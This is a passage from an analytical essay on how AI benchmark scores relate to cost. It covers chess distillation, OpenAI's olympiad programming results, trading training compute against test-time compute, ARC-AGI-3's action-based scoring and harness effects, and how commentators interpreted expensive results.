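They also give a few positions that the network evaluated better than a search did. In one, Stockfish still rated the position as an easy win for itself after examining 11 billion positions, while the network correctly rated it as a likely draw. Monroe and Chalmers picked these positions to illustrate the network's strengths, so they don't show how often this happens. But they do show that a learned skill can be more than a worse copy of a search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studied a closely related network, which won all five of its games against a strong amateur without any search.

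In chess, then, the system that uses less compute has most of the ability of the one that uses more. This is also evidence that the earlier search didn't succeed by luck. A network can learn a skill from a search and apply it to new positions only if the search's choices follow a pattern.

This route requires a way to score the results of the search. Chess has rules that determine who won, and programs have tests. Ord expects distillation to be harder in areas without such a ground truth, although he suggests that a model could write many essays, revise them and keep the best for training. A model would then have to judge the essays, and the next model would learn the judge's mistakes.

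### From 10,000 samples to a better model

OpenAI made a similar comparison for language models in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. Its model o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training on programming, entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the same time limit as the human contestants. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem but could submit only 50 per problem, so a hand-designed procedure chose which to submit.

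The model wrote code to generate test inputs, and the procedure grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all of them. The procedure scored each group using a trained scoring model and the programs' results on tests, then submitted the best program from the best group. OpenAI's engineers had tuned the weights in this procedure on problems from earlier years.

OpenAI's later test of o3 used the same six problems but a different procedure. The maximum score was 600, and a gold medal required about 360.

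| System | How it chose its submissions | Submissions per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Hand-designed selection | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | None needed | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | The samples that used the most computation | 50 | 395.64 |

The third row shows what o1-ioi could have scored if it had not had to choose, which is a kind of coverage. The hand-designed selection recovered only 57 of the 206 points between a random choice and this ceiling. o3 exceeded the ceiling with a very crude rule. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, o1-ioi's rating rose from 1807 to 2214 with the full selection procedure, while o3 reached 2724.

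OpenAI attributes the gain to further reinforcement learning and says that o3 learned some of the checking for itself. This is plausible, but the comparison has limits. OpenAI tested its own models, and it tested o3 after the contest, although it reports that o3's training data ended before then and that a search found none of the problems in the data. The company gave no score for a single sample and no cost for either system. o3's samples may have been much longer, so we can't tell whether its higher score took less computation.

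The result therefore shows that better training replaced the hand-designed selection, not that it replaced sampling. Other developers still use the older approach. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, by generating programs on a large scale, grouping them by behaviour and ranking the groups. Massive search can still help a model achieve a result it would otherwise miss.

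### Trading training against test-time computation

The chess and programming examples suggest that computation during training can substitute for computation at test time. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes and varied how much they searched during play. On a nine-by-nine board, ten times as much training computation allowed a network to play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. This reduction stops once the search consists of a single position.

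Jones had expected a system to need much less computation at test time than in training. His explanation for why the two amounts are so close is that a system at test time has to find a good answer to just the one problem it is given, while training has to improve its answers to every problem it might meet.

The estimates for language models are similar. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated that a developer could cut training computation by a factor of ten by using 10 to 100 times as much computation at test time. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models on difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that models trained with ten times as many operations reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes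 the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25-fold, but these token counts give a ratio of about 14. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found the same tradeoff within a single model, OLMo-2-32B. As its training progressed, the model needed less test-time computation to answer a given number of tricky arithmetic questions correctly.

At Jones's rate, training o3-preview with about 80 times as much computation could have replaced the 170-fold increase in test-time computation between its two ARC runs. That rate comes from a board game and is doubtful for a language model, but it gives a sense of scale. Ord cites an estimate that the computation used to train language models grew about fivefold per year up to 2024, and at that pace an 80-fold increase takes nearly three years. The cost of matching o3-preview's higher score fell much faster than that, so more training computation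 can't be the only reason.

The trade also costs money, so developers will make it only for capabilities that enough people want. Suppose doing ten times as much training raises the training cost from $10 million to $100 million and cuts the cost of each answer from $15 to $1. The extra training pays for itself after about 6.4 million answers. If the world needs only a thousand such answers, it is cheaper to keep paying $15, and the price may never fall.

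A model with more training is usually more capable than the weaker model whose expensive score it matches. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training scored higher at every token budget, and beyond some point additional tokens stopped helping. So although the two systems tie on one score, the better-trained model can solve harder problems that the other would fail however much was spent.

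### Smaller models with the same score

Companies can also reduce costs by making models smaller. The Chinchilla rule, a common rule for dividing a training budget between a model's size and its training text, accounts only for the cost of training. A smaller model trained on more text than the rule recommends costs more to train to the same quality, but each token it generates costs less, which matters when customers buy trillions of them. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models are shrinking relative to the recommended size by about 42% per year.

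A smaller model that matches a larger one's benchmark score may still lack some of its abilities. Ruiloba Portilla cites research suggesting that models below a critical size can't learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up their limited capacity. A benchmark made of common tasks would not show this difference.

Search can close the gap between a small model and a large one on some tasks and not on others. Two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, give some evidence for this. The larger was trained with about nine times as much computation and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, each additional token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more from additional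 tokens. A tie on one benchmark therefore doesn't mean two models are equally capable.

### High ARC scores from models that can do nothing else

Of the causes of falling costs, training on tasks like the benchmark's own most weakens the defenders' argument. The small model from Cognizant that solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks can't read text, because its vocabulary has only 14 symbols, ten for the colours and four for marking the layout of the grids. Its training data included the demonstration pairs of the tasks it was tested on, but not the answers.

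If a graphics processor rents for $3 per hour, training and answering, which took just over four hours, cost about $13, or three cents per task. The smaller o3-preview run scored 82.8% on the same tasks at roughly $22 each, about 700 times as much. On these figures, the price of a score in this range has fallen sharply, but a model that handles only coloured grids doesn't have the ability of a general language model.

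Cognizant's model is narrow even within ARC. It scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, and a combination of eight such models scored about 22%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell much less, from 98% on ARC-AGI-1 to 77% on ARC-AGI-2. Cognizant says the result doesn't mean specialised models can replace general ones.

The cheapest result of this kind is mvakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. That price covers an hour and a half of training on a consumer graphics card and answering all 400 public tasks. The score fell to 20% when the model trained on each task separately, so more than half of it depended on learning from many puzzles together. The same approach scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

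Although mvakde's model is narrow, mvakde argues that large language models have a similar problem. Like ARC Prize, mvakde suspects that these models have had heavy practice on such puzzles, and adds that ARC Prize's charts leave out the cost of that practice. According to mvakde, the practice explains why models that did well on ARC-AGI-1 did badly on ARC-AGI-2 at first, and why models without the later stages of training still score in single digits. The explanation is plausible, but a generally able model would also score lower on a harder test, and mvakde has no access to the companies' training data.

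Practice therefore explains some unknown share of the fall in the price of ARC scores. The best check is to compare the systems on tasks unrelated to grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro also does well on Artificial Analysis' broad index, so its low price on ARC can't come only from practice on ARC puzzles. If a model had been tested only on ARC, a cheap score there would be weak evidence that general ability had become cheap.

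### What the later run shows about the earlier one

Suppose a later general model can do everything o3-preview did for 50 cents per puzzle. If intelligence is defined by efficiency, the later model gets the credit, because the o3-preview run still used 57 million tokens per puzzle. Chollet's 2019 formula might not credit the later model either, since it penalises the extra practice that may have made the model cheap to run.

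A capability-based definition ignores price, so under it o3-preview earned full credit for its 87.5% in December 2024. Defenders of this definition don't need to predict that costs will fall. Under a definition that counts cost, the prediction doesn't help the case for an expensive system.

A cheap run is evidence about an earlier expensive one in two situations. The first is when both runs use the same model. If somebody had found a way to reach 87.5% with o3-preview using only six samples, the other 1,018 samples would have been unnecessary, and the model would have been better than its cost suggested. The second is when the later model learned from the earlier one's search, as in chess, because that learning shows that the expensive successes followed a pattern. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether any later model learned from o3-preview's attempts.

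The prediction does answer the separate complaint that an expensive capability doesn't matter in practice. An expensive run shows that a machine can solve the problem and sets an upper limit on the cost, so it can be a useful forecast. In 2022, AlphaCode needed up to a million programs per problem to perform like a median contestant. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 reached the 89th percentile on Codeforces without a procedure designed for contests.

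Such a forecast gives little information about timing. About 27 years passed between Deep Blue's victory and the first networks that played at grandmaster level without search, although faster computers and better search had made strong chess programs cheap long before then. There is also a selection effect, because people remember the expensive demonstrations that became cheap and forget those that led nowhere.

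Ord points out that a long delay before costs fall could be useful. If the first systems to match people at important work cost more than the people do, researchers would have time to study them, and governments to see them working, before they became cheap enough to change the economy.

### Capabilities without a demonstrated fall in price

The argument that costs will fall is an extrapolation, and some capabilities have no trend to extrapolate. For long tasks, it is disputed whether the price is rising. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, judged by how long people take to do it. That length has grown exponentially for years, but Ord objects that the charts leave out what the agents cost. If the cost of the longest tasks is also growing rapidly, the trend shows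 that agents can complete them but does not show that using agents for them is affordable.

A reply from Redwood Research compares each agent's cost with the cost of a person doing the same task. For tasks of the length that each leading model completes half the time, this ratio has not risen from one model to the next. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of tasks that agents can complete still doubled about every three months. This is good evidence against larger budgets being what drives the trend. It doesn't show that any particular long task has become cheaper, because a constant ratio to human cost means that the agent's cost grows with the length of the task.

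It is hard to measure how much the cost of discoveries has fallen. A later model that cheaply repeats one of GPT-6 Astra's proofs of Erdős's conjectures may have been trained on the published proof. Researchers would have to give each new model unsolved problems of similar difficulty, but nobody knows how difficult a problem is until somebody solves it.

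## How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions instead of dollars

Dollar costs change whenever a company changes its prices. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, measures efficiency by the number of moves a system makes in an unfamiliar game. A system that wins in few moves scores well even if choosing them cost a lot of money.

### The games

*ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 turn-based games, of which 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private and used for ARC Prize's competition. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action per turn. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so the player isn't penalised for thinking slowly.

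Players get no explanation of the rules or the goal. A model's prompt contains only an instruction to win the game and directions for submitting its next action. The games contain no words or numbers and no conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy introduction. Later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

ARC Prize tried to keep programs from winning by luck. The games must be hard enough that a program making a million random moves beats no level after the first. First levels can be easier, and in the game ls20, random play beats the first level about once in 355 attempts.

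About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them had completed without any practice. It therefore says that humans can solve 100% of the games, though a typical person could not solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another.

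### How moves become a score

For each level that a system completes, the score compares its number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

ARC-AGI-3 divides the human baseline's action count by the system's and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Without the squaring, a system that took twice as many actions as a person would score 50%, and ARC Prize thought this would not separate wasteful play clearly enough from near-human play.

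At launch, the baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score more than 1, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize changed both rules in April 2026. The baseline is now the median number of actions among people who finished the level, or the higher of the middle two if an even number finished. Suppose five people finished a level in 8, 10, 12, 15 and 30 actions. Under the launch rule the baseline was 10, so a system that took 12 actions scored 69%. Now the baseline is 12 and the same system scores 100%.

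ARC Prize made this change because an unlucky early choice in one game could put the lowest action count out of reach, however well a player did afterwards. It also raised the maximum level score to 1.15, so that a player who beat the baseline on every level but one could still reach 100% overall. The paper's equation caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow 1.32, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 1.15.

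Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, which add up to 15. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 67% here. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

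ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, because testing a frontier model on every game can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Completing a level at that point would earn only 4%, so the cut-off barely affects the score. The 1% example can't occur in an official run, because ARC Prize would stop the system after 50 actions.

### What the score charges for

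An action counts only if it affects the state of the game, so reasoning, tool calls and discarded drafts don't count. Suppose a game has five keys and a level can be solved with ten key presses. There are about 9.8 million sequences of that length, and a system that tries them in the game will run out of actions after a handful of sequences. If the system has worked out the rules, it can instead check any number of sequences in its own reasoning, submit the right one and score 100%.

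The score therefore penalises brute force in the game but not in planning. As in Chollet's 2019 formula, only new information counts, and a system gets that by making moves, not by reasoning about earlier ones. Even unlimited computation doesn't help a system that has the rules wrong, because its plans will rely on those wrong rules.

*ARC-AGI-3* says that the action count captures data, time, computation and risk in one number. This is reasonable for data and risk, since each move yields an observation and may lose a life. But the paper gives no argument that fewer actions mean less computation, and its rules let a system use more computation to take fewer actions.

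The preview competition in summer 2025 was an early test of how far trial and error could go. The winner, a small network that learned which actions would change the screen, scored 12.58%, and the runner-up, which mapped the states it had visited, scored 6.71%. ARC Prize says both explored as much of each game as possible, hoping to find a winning combination. Their scores were far higher than those of the leading language models at the full launch, although the two tests used different games.

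### From 0.50% to 62.7%

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the first published results, in March 2026, with 0.37%. In the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%, up from 0.25%. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. A more lenient baseline can't explain that drop, so the two tables must also differ in some other way. A perfect first level is worth 4.8% in a six-level game, so a system would score about 0.50% if it played the first level perfectly in one game out of ten and completed nothing else.

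ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined why slightly later models failed. They often understood what a single action did but not the general rule behind it. Some mistook the game for one they knew from training, and some beat a level without learning anything they could use on the next.

By late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, compared with 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On 3 September ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra. It had tested the model at several levels of reasoning effort and with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to summarise long histories.

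| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score | Standard harness: cost | Provider adapter: score | Provider adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

A system would score about 62.7%, as Astra did, if it finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or if it matched the baseline on nearly all levels but failed the hardest ones. The score therefore doesn't show how many levels Astra completed.

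ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, notes that this figure is from the maximum-effort run with the adapter and covers only the levels Astra completed. On average, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level. Most of that advantage doesn't affect the score because of the cap, which gives a system that halves the human action count no more credit than one that beats it by a small margin.

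### The effect of the harness

OpenAI had already shown in July that memory loss could account for much of a low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again before each move. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest moves instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

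The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. These scores don't show which model is better, because Sol played the public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones Opus 5 played. The article also reports that Chollet considers a harness unfair if it was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to every customer if the tester reports the settings and the cost.

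Some evidence supports his distinction. In ARC Prize's early tests, on a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built with a few public games in mind. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize has also released a harness that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, which makes it a small example of Block's lookup table.

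The adapter contains nothing about the games, so it is not of that kind, but it still raises the score greatly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than its best result with the standard harness. It adds that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. On that harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so the new model accounts for a gain of 55 points, and the adapter added another 36 at maximum effort.

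Some published figures changed around the launch. According to TNW, OpenAI's draft for journalists gave 98.6%, while the live post gave 99.99%. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched to its best run. The adapter scores vary by a point or so without following the effort setting, which suggests that the differences are mostly noise. Chollet gave the standard result as 66% in a post, while the table gives 62.7%. In late October, the news site EconoTimes still reported ARC Prize's two original figures.

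### Why more reasoning cost less

With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. More reasoning per move thus coincided with a much higher score and a 46% lower cost. By contrast, o3-preview scored about 12 points higher when it used 170 times as many tokens.

ARC Prize's explanation is that Astra needed fewer actions at higher effort, and each action requires another call to the model. A call is expensive even when the model does little reasoning, because it must process the game state and its notes. A grid has 4,096 cells, and OpenAI says its models use about one token per character for such grids. At Astra's list price of $10 per million input tokens, reported by TNW, reading a single new grid costs at least four cents, and rereading earlier moves can cost far more.

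Suppose reading costs 20 cents per move. If a system also spends 5 cents per move on thinking and needs 100 moves, the game costs $25. If it spends 20 cents per move on thinking and needs only 40 moves, the game costs $16, which is 36% less even though each move costs 60% more.

Trial and error is expensive here because every trial has a fixed charge. o3-preview had no such charge when it wrote 1,024 attempts at a puzzle, since it read only a few small grids and almost all of the cost came from writing. The saving isn't guaranteed for other models either. A stuck model adds charges for useless moves up to the cut-off, but it also skips the later levels, which makes early failure cheaper.

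The adapter also reduced costs. With it, every listed run cost between $17,000 and $20,000, and effort made little difference. TNW reports that when both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.66 times faster. Astra no longer had to reconstruct its earlier reasoning, so extra effort saved less.

### Few actions, many dollars

Astra beat the median human on actions but cost far more. If the cheapest run in the table covered all 55 semi-private games, it cost about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid people $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They tried somewhere between six and nine games per session, so an attempt cost roughly $15 to $25. People succeeded on 42% of their attempts at public games, so each success cost about $35 to $60. Astra cost five to nine times that per game. The human figure includes recruitment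 and idle time, which makes the gap look smaller, but Astra was also playing harder games.

The kind of efficiency that matters depends on how slow, risky or expensive each action is in the real task. If a chemist's experiment takes a week, or a robot can break what it handles, it's worth using a lot of computation to avoid one wrong step. When trials are quick and harmless, counting them is misleading. Astra's proofs of Erdős's conjectures depended on running Lean repeatedly, and a score that counted each run as a loss of efficiency would penalise a sensible way of working. For repetitive office tasks, an employer will care about the dollar cost.

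ARC Prize's leaderboard plots action efficiency on one axis and cost on the other. This is better than a single combined score because readers can decide how to weigh the two.

### Whether the search has moved inside the model

The critics of o3-preview could object that ARC-AGI-3 only hides brute force. A system could write a thousand plans before each move, vote on them and submit the winner, and no one could tell from the score. The games also suit hidden search because they are deterministic, so a player who has worked out the rules can predict exactly what any sequence of moves will do.

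The costs limit how much of this Astra can have done. TNW gives its price as $50 per million output tokens. Even if all $18,817 for the 99.9% run had been spent on output, it would have paid for about 6.8 million tokens per game. That is an eighth of what o3-preview used on a single ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, and those tokens had to cover six or more levels. Unless OpenAI did a lot of computation without billing for it, Astra can't have drawn anything like 1,024 long samples per move.

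The 96.7% score at an effort setting of "none" is even better evidence. At that setting the model should do little or no private reasoning before it acts, yet it played almost as well as at any other. It could still have planned in its visible replies, so the result doesn't rule out search, but it makes massive search an unlikely explanation.

ARC Prize's account of how Astra played also suggests that Astra did not rely on exhaustive search. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. The earlier models had failed at this step, and a player with such rules needs far fewer candidate plans.

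Search may instead have moved into training, as happened in chess. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, so direct practice on them is unlikely, but the test doesn't measure how many other games a model played before its release. Some of the efficiency measured at test time may come from search done during training, which neither axis of the leaderboard includes.

### The $10,000 limit

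In December 2024, o3-preview's score of 87.5% did not qualify for the ARC-AGI-1 leaderboard because the run cost more than $10,000. In September 2026, ARC Prize still stated in its leaderboard notes that it listed only systems below that amount. Every Astra run in the table above cost at least $17,332, yet ARC Prize announced both of Astra's headline scores as leaderboard results.

The note is probably left over from the earlier benchmarks. The $10,000 limit allowed $100 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1's 100 semi-private puzzles, and it allows about $182 per game on 55 long games. *ARC-AGI-3* had already said that testing a frontier model would cost tens of thousands of dollars. Enforcing the limit strictly would leave the best-performing model off the list.

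Applying the old limit to o3-preview but not to Astra is still inconsistent if the limit is meant to reflect what intelligence is. The limit makes more sense as a practical rule about which runs ARC Prize can afford to verify and compare. On that reading, ARC Prize excluded o3-preview in 2024 because of the size of the run, not because of a judgement about the model's ability.

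## How different people read the same expensive results

People disagreed about what o3-preview's score of 87.5% at thousands of dollars per puzzle meant, though almost nobody disputed the figures ARC Prize published. Their reactions also differed when later systems matched the score for far less money.

### Judgements of the o3-preview run

Chollet praised the run strongly but added firm caveats. In ARC Prize's December 2024 post, he wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" and that the system was arguably approaching human-level performance on ARC puzzles, but he denied that it was AGI. On 6 January 2025 he wrote on Bluesky that people didn't appreciate how simple ARC-AGI-1 was. He described it as the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. He said that a system that failed it could barely adapt,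 and that passing it showed some fluid intelligence but gave little idea of how much.

The two statements are compatible, because going from none of an ability to a little of it can be a breakthrough. But the emphasis did change, and calling a test very simple just after a machine has passed it looks suspicious. In Chollet's defence, he had already written in the December post that passing ARC-AGI isn't the same as achieving AGI, and that ARC Prize had repeated this dozens of times during the year.

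Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, responded the day after the announcement in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*. He called the best results "truly impressive" and the system "insanely expensive", citing an estimate that its most accurate version cost about 1,000 times as much as paying online workers. ARC Prize's current figures give a ratio of 900. Most of his objections were unrelated to price. OpenAI had chosen what to show, the public couldn't try the system, and the demonstration covered only mathematics, programming and puzzles, where a developer may be able to generate many practice problems in advance. He had seen no evidence that o3 worked reliably on open-ended problems.

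In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Melanie Mitchell listed the assumptions that make ARC a useful test: a solver should need little or no training on ARC itself, and it should work out each rule from a few demonstrations. o3-preview did work out rules from a few demonstrations, but OpenAI had trained it on most of ARC's public training set, which conflicts with the first assumption.

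Toby Ord objected to the amount of work. In posts on Twitter, he calculated that the larger run had produced about 137 pages in each of its 1,024 attempts, for a total of 43 million words per puzzle, nearly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He put the cost at about $30,000 per puzzle, ARC Prize's estimate at the time, and added that his ten-year-old child could solve such puzzles in about four minutes. He thought the run had achieved something, but that this was "not how intelligence solves the puzzle".

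Ord's word count is right, since 57 million tokens come to about 43 million words. The comparison with a child is harder to interpret because nobody knows how to count the words, or the computation, in four minutes of a child's thinking. The larger run took 13.8 minutes per puzzle, so the gap in time is small. The objection also applies mainly to the larger run. The smaller one wrote roughly 250,000 words per puzzle, still the length of several novels, and scored only about 12 points lower.

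Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* suggests that some of the enthusiasm comes from many people misreading the charts. OpenAI's charts for o1 used a logarithmic axis for compute, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute instead of adding a fixed amount. A straight line that looks like steady progress therefore means that each further gain takes several times as much compute as the last. o3-preview gained 11.8 points from about 7.4 doublings of compute, or 1.6 points per doubling. At that rate, raising the score from 87.5% to 95% would take nearly five more doublings and cost about $120,000 per puzzle.

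Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has made a general case for paying such prices, though he was not judging the ARC run. In *RL for LLMs*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, Brown (2026) asked what people would pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, or for new life-saving drugs. He also called large-scale test-time compute "a window into the future", because a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. That 10,000-fold fall would be faster than any of the price trends discussed earlier, including the exceptional one for ARC's highest scores.

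Brown takes cost into account. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk for the machine-learning conference ICML, he argued that single-number benchmarks hide important trends and proposed plotting performance against compute. ARC Prize has asked for much the same thing since December 2024. Brown works for a company that sells test-time compute, which is a reason to check his forecasts, but his employer doesn't change the value of a proof or a drug.

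Brown notes on another slide that the benefit of majority voting levels off before 100 samples. If OpenAI used a vote in the o3-preview run, and if ARC puzzles follow the same pattern, a run at a tenth of the price might have scored almost as well. OpenAI would then have chosen to spend much of the $4,560 per puzzle without needing to.

The complaint about brute force continued after those prices fell. In a 2026 online discussion, one commenter pointed out that GPT-5.5 at its highest setting cost $1.87 and used 40,000 to 60,000 tokens per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The commenter wrote that this was a lot for puzzles people can mostly solve at a glance, and that it suggested the model was still doing some brute-forcing.

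The evidence for that is weak. A single o3-preview attempt was about 56,000 tokens long, so GPT-5.5's whole budget would cover one long line of reasoning, not a thousand attempts. The model may still try and reject many rules within that budget, but a person may do the same. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles aren't easy for people either, since ARC Prize's average human participant scored 60%.

### How one result can move two people differently

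Ord and Brown can both be right about o3-preview, because Ord asks whether the system solves a puzzle the way an intelligent solver would, while Brown asks what an answer is worth.

The size of a rational change of mind depends on the question. It follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a claim is true after a new result:

new belief = (old belief × *a*) / (old belief × *a* + (1 − old belief) × *b*)

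Here *a* is the chance of seeing the result if the claim is true, and *b* is the chance if the claim is false. Suppose two people learn of the 87.5% score. The numbers below are invented, and each person starts 20% confident in a different claim.

| Claim | Old belief | *a* | *b* | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system built on a language model can solve unfamiliar puzzles | 20% | 60% | 2% | 88% |
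| Within a year, such a system will solve them for less than a person costs | 20% | 60% | 40% | 27% |

Suppose one person is asking whether language models can solve unfamiliar puzzles at all, and another is asking whether they will stay expensive for years. An expensive success makes the first person almost certain that they can solve such puzzles, but barely changes the second person's view. Both have reasoned correctly, because the success would be very surprising if models couldn't solve these puzzles and much less surprising if they were going to stay expensive.

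Moving the standard is different because the claim stays the same and *b* changes after the result is known. Suppose the first person had always thought that a system without real adaptability had only a 2% chance of reaching such a score. After seeing the score, they decide that enough attempts would have produced it anyway and raise *b* to 50%. The result then hardly changes their belief, which ends up at only 23%.

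Sometimes a new fact about how the system got the result should change *b*. OpenAI's training on ARC puzzles is one example, because practice makes a high score more likely for a system that adapts poorly. The length of the transcripts alone should change *b* very little, because 1,024 blind guesses would almost never solve an ARC puzzle. Still, one forum user wrote that the o3 result had seemed more exciting before they knew about the 43 million words.

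One can check whether the person published the condition, or something that implies it, before the result came out, and whether they also apply it to results that suit them. A condition proposed afterwards may still be good, but it needs a better justification than that it rules out the result.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Chollet made two forecasts in December 2024 that we can now assess. One was that the cost of such performance would fall dramatically over the next few months and years. He was right. Within a year, Gemini 3 Pro matched the smaller o3-preview run for about 50 cents per puzzle, a tenth of what ARC Prize says it would pay a person. But he gave no figure or date, so many outcomes would have counted as a success.

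The other forecast was that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even at high compute. The released o3 scored about 3%, but it was a different model from the one in the forecast, so its score doesn't show how close the forecast was. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a forum post, treats that score as conclusive evidence against the economist Tyler Cowen's claim that o3 was AGI. It is strong evidence if AGI has to match ordinary people on new puzzles. But a day after making the claim, Cowen had written that he didn't mind if others didn't want to call o3 AGI, so a later result could contradict little of his position.

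ARC-AGI-2 scores then rose quickly:

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Released o3, medium effort | 2.9% |
| End of 2025 | Winner of the year's competition (private set) | 24% |
| December 2025 | Best systems, according to Mike Knoop | 40–50% |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |

The last two scores are from OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which also lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 90.4%. In December 2024, Chollet wrote that a smart person could score over 95% on the new benchmark without training. Seventeen months after o3 scored 2.9%, a commercial model had roughly reached that level, though it may have been trained extensively on similar puzzles.

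Knoop's figure appears in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, a forum thread that reproduces part of a Fast Company article about the launch of ARC-AGI-3. Chollet predicted there that scores on the new benchmark would rise as they had on the old one, but that this would be harder and more expensive. He was right about the expense, because a full run costs tens of thousands of dollars rather than a few dollars per puzzle, but raising scores doesn't seem to have been harder. ARC-AGI-2 scores took more than a year to pass 90%, while Astra reached 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, and 99.9% with the adapter, within six months of the benchmark's release.

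The Algorithmic Bridge came closer in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. It noted that ARC-AGI-3 would be saturated by the end of the year if the line on the chart continued. Astra saturated the benchmark in September with the adapter, but not with the standard harness.

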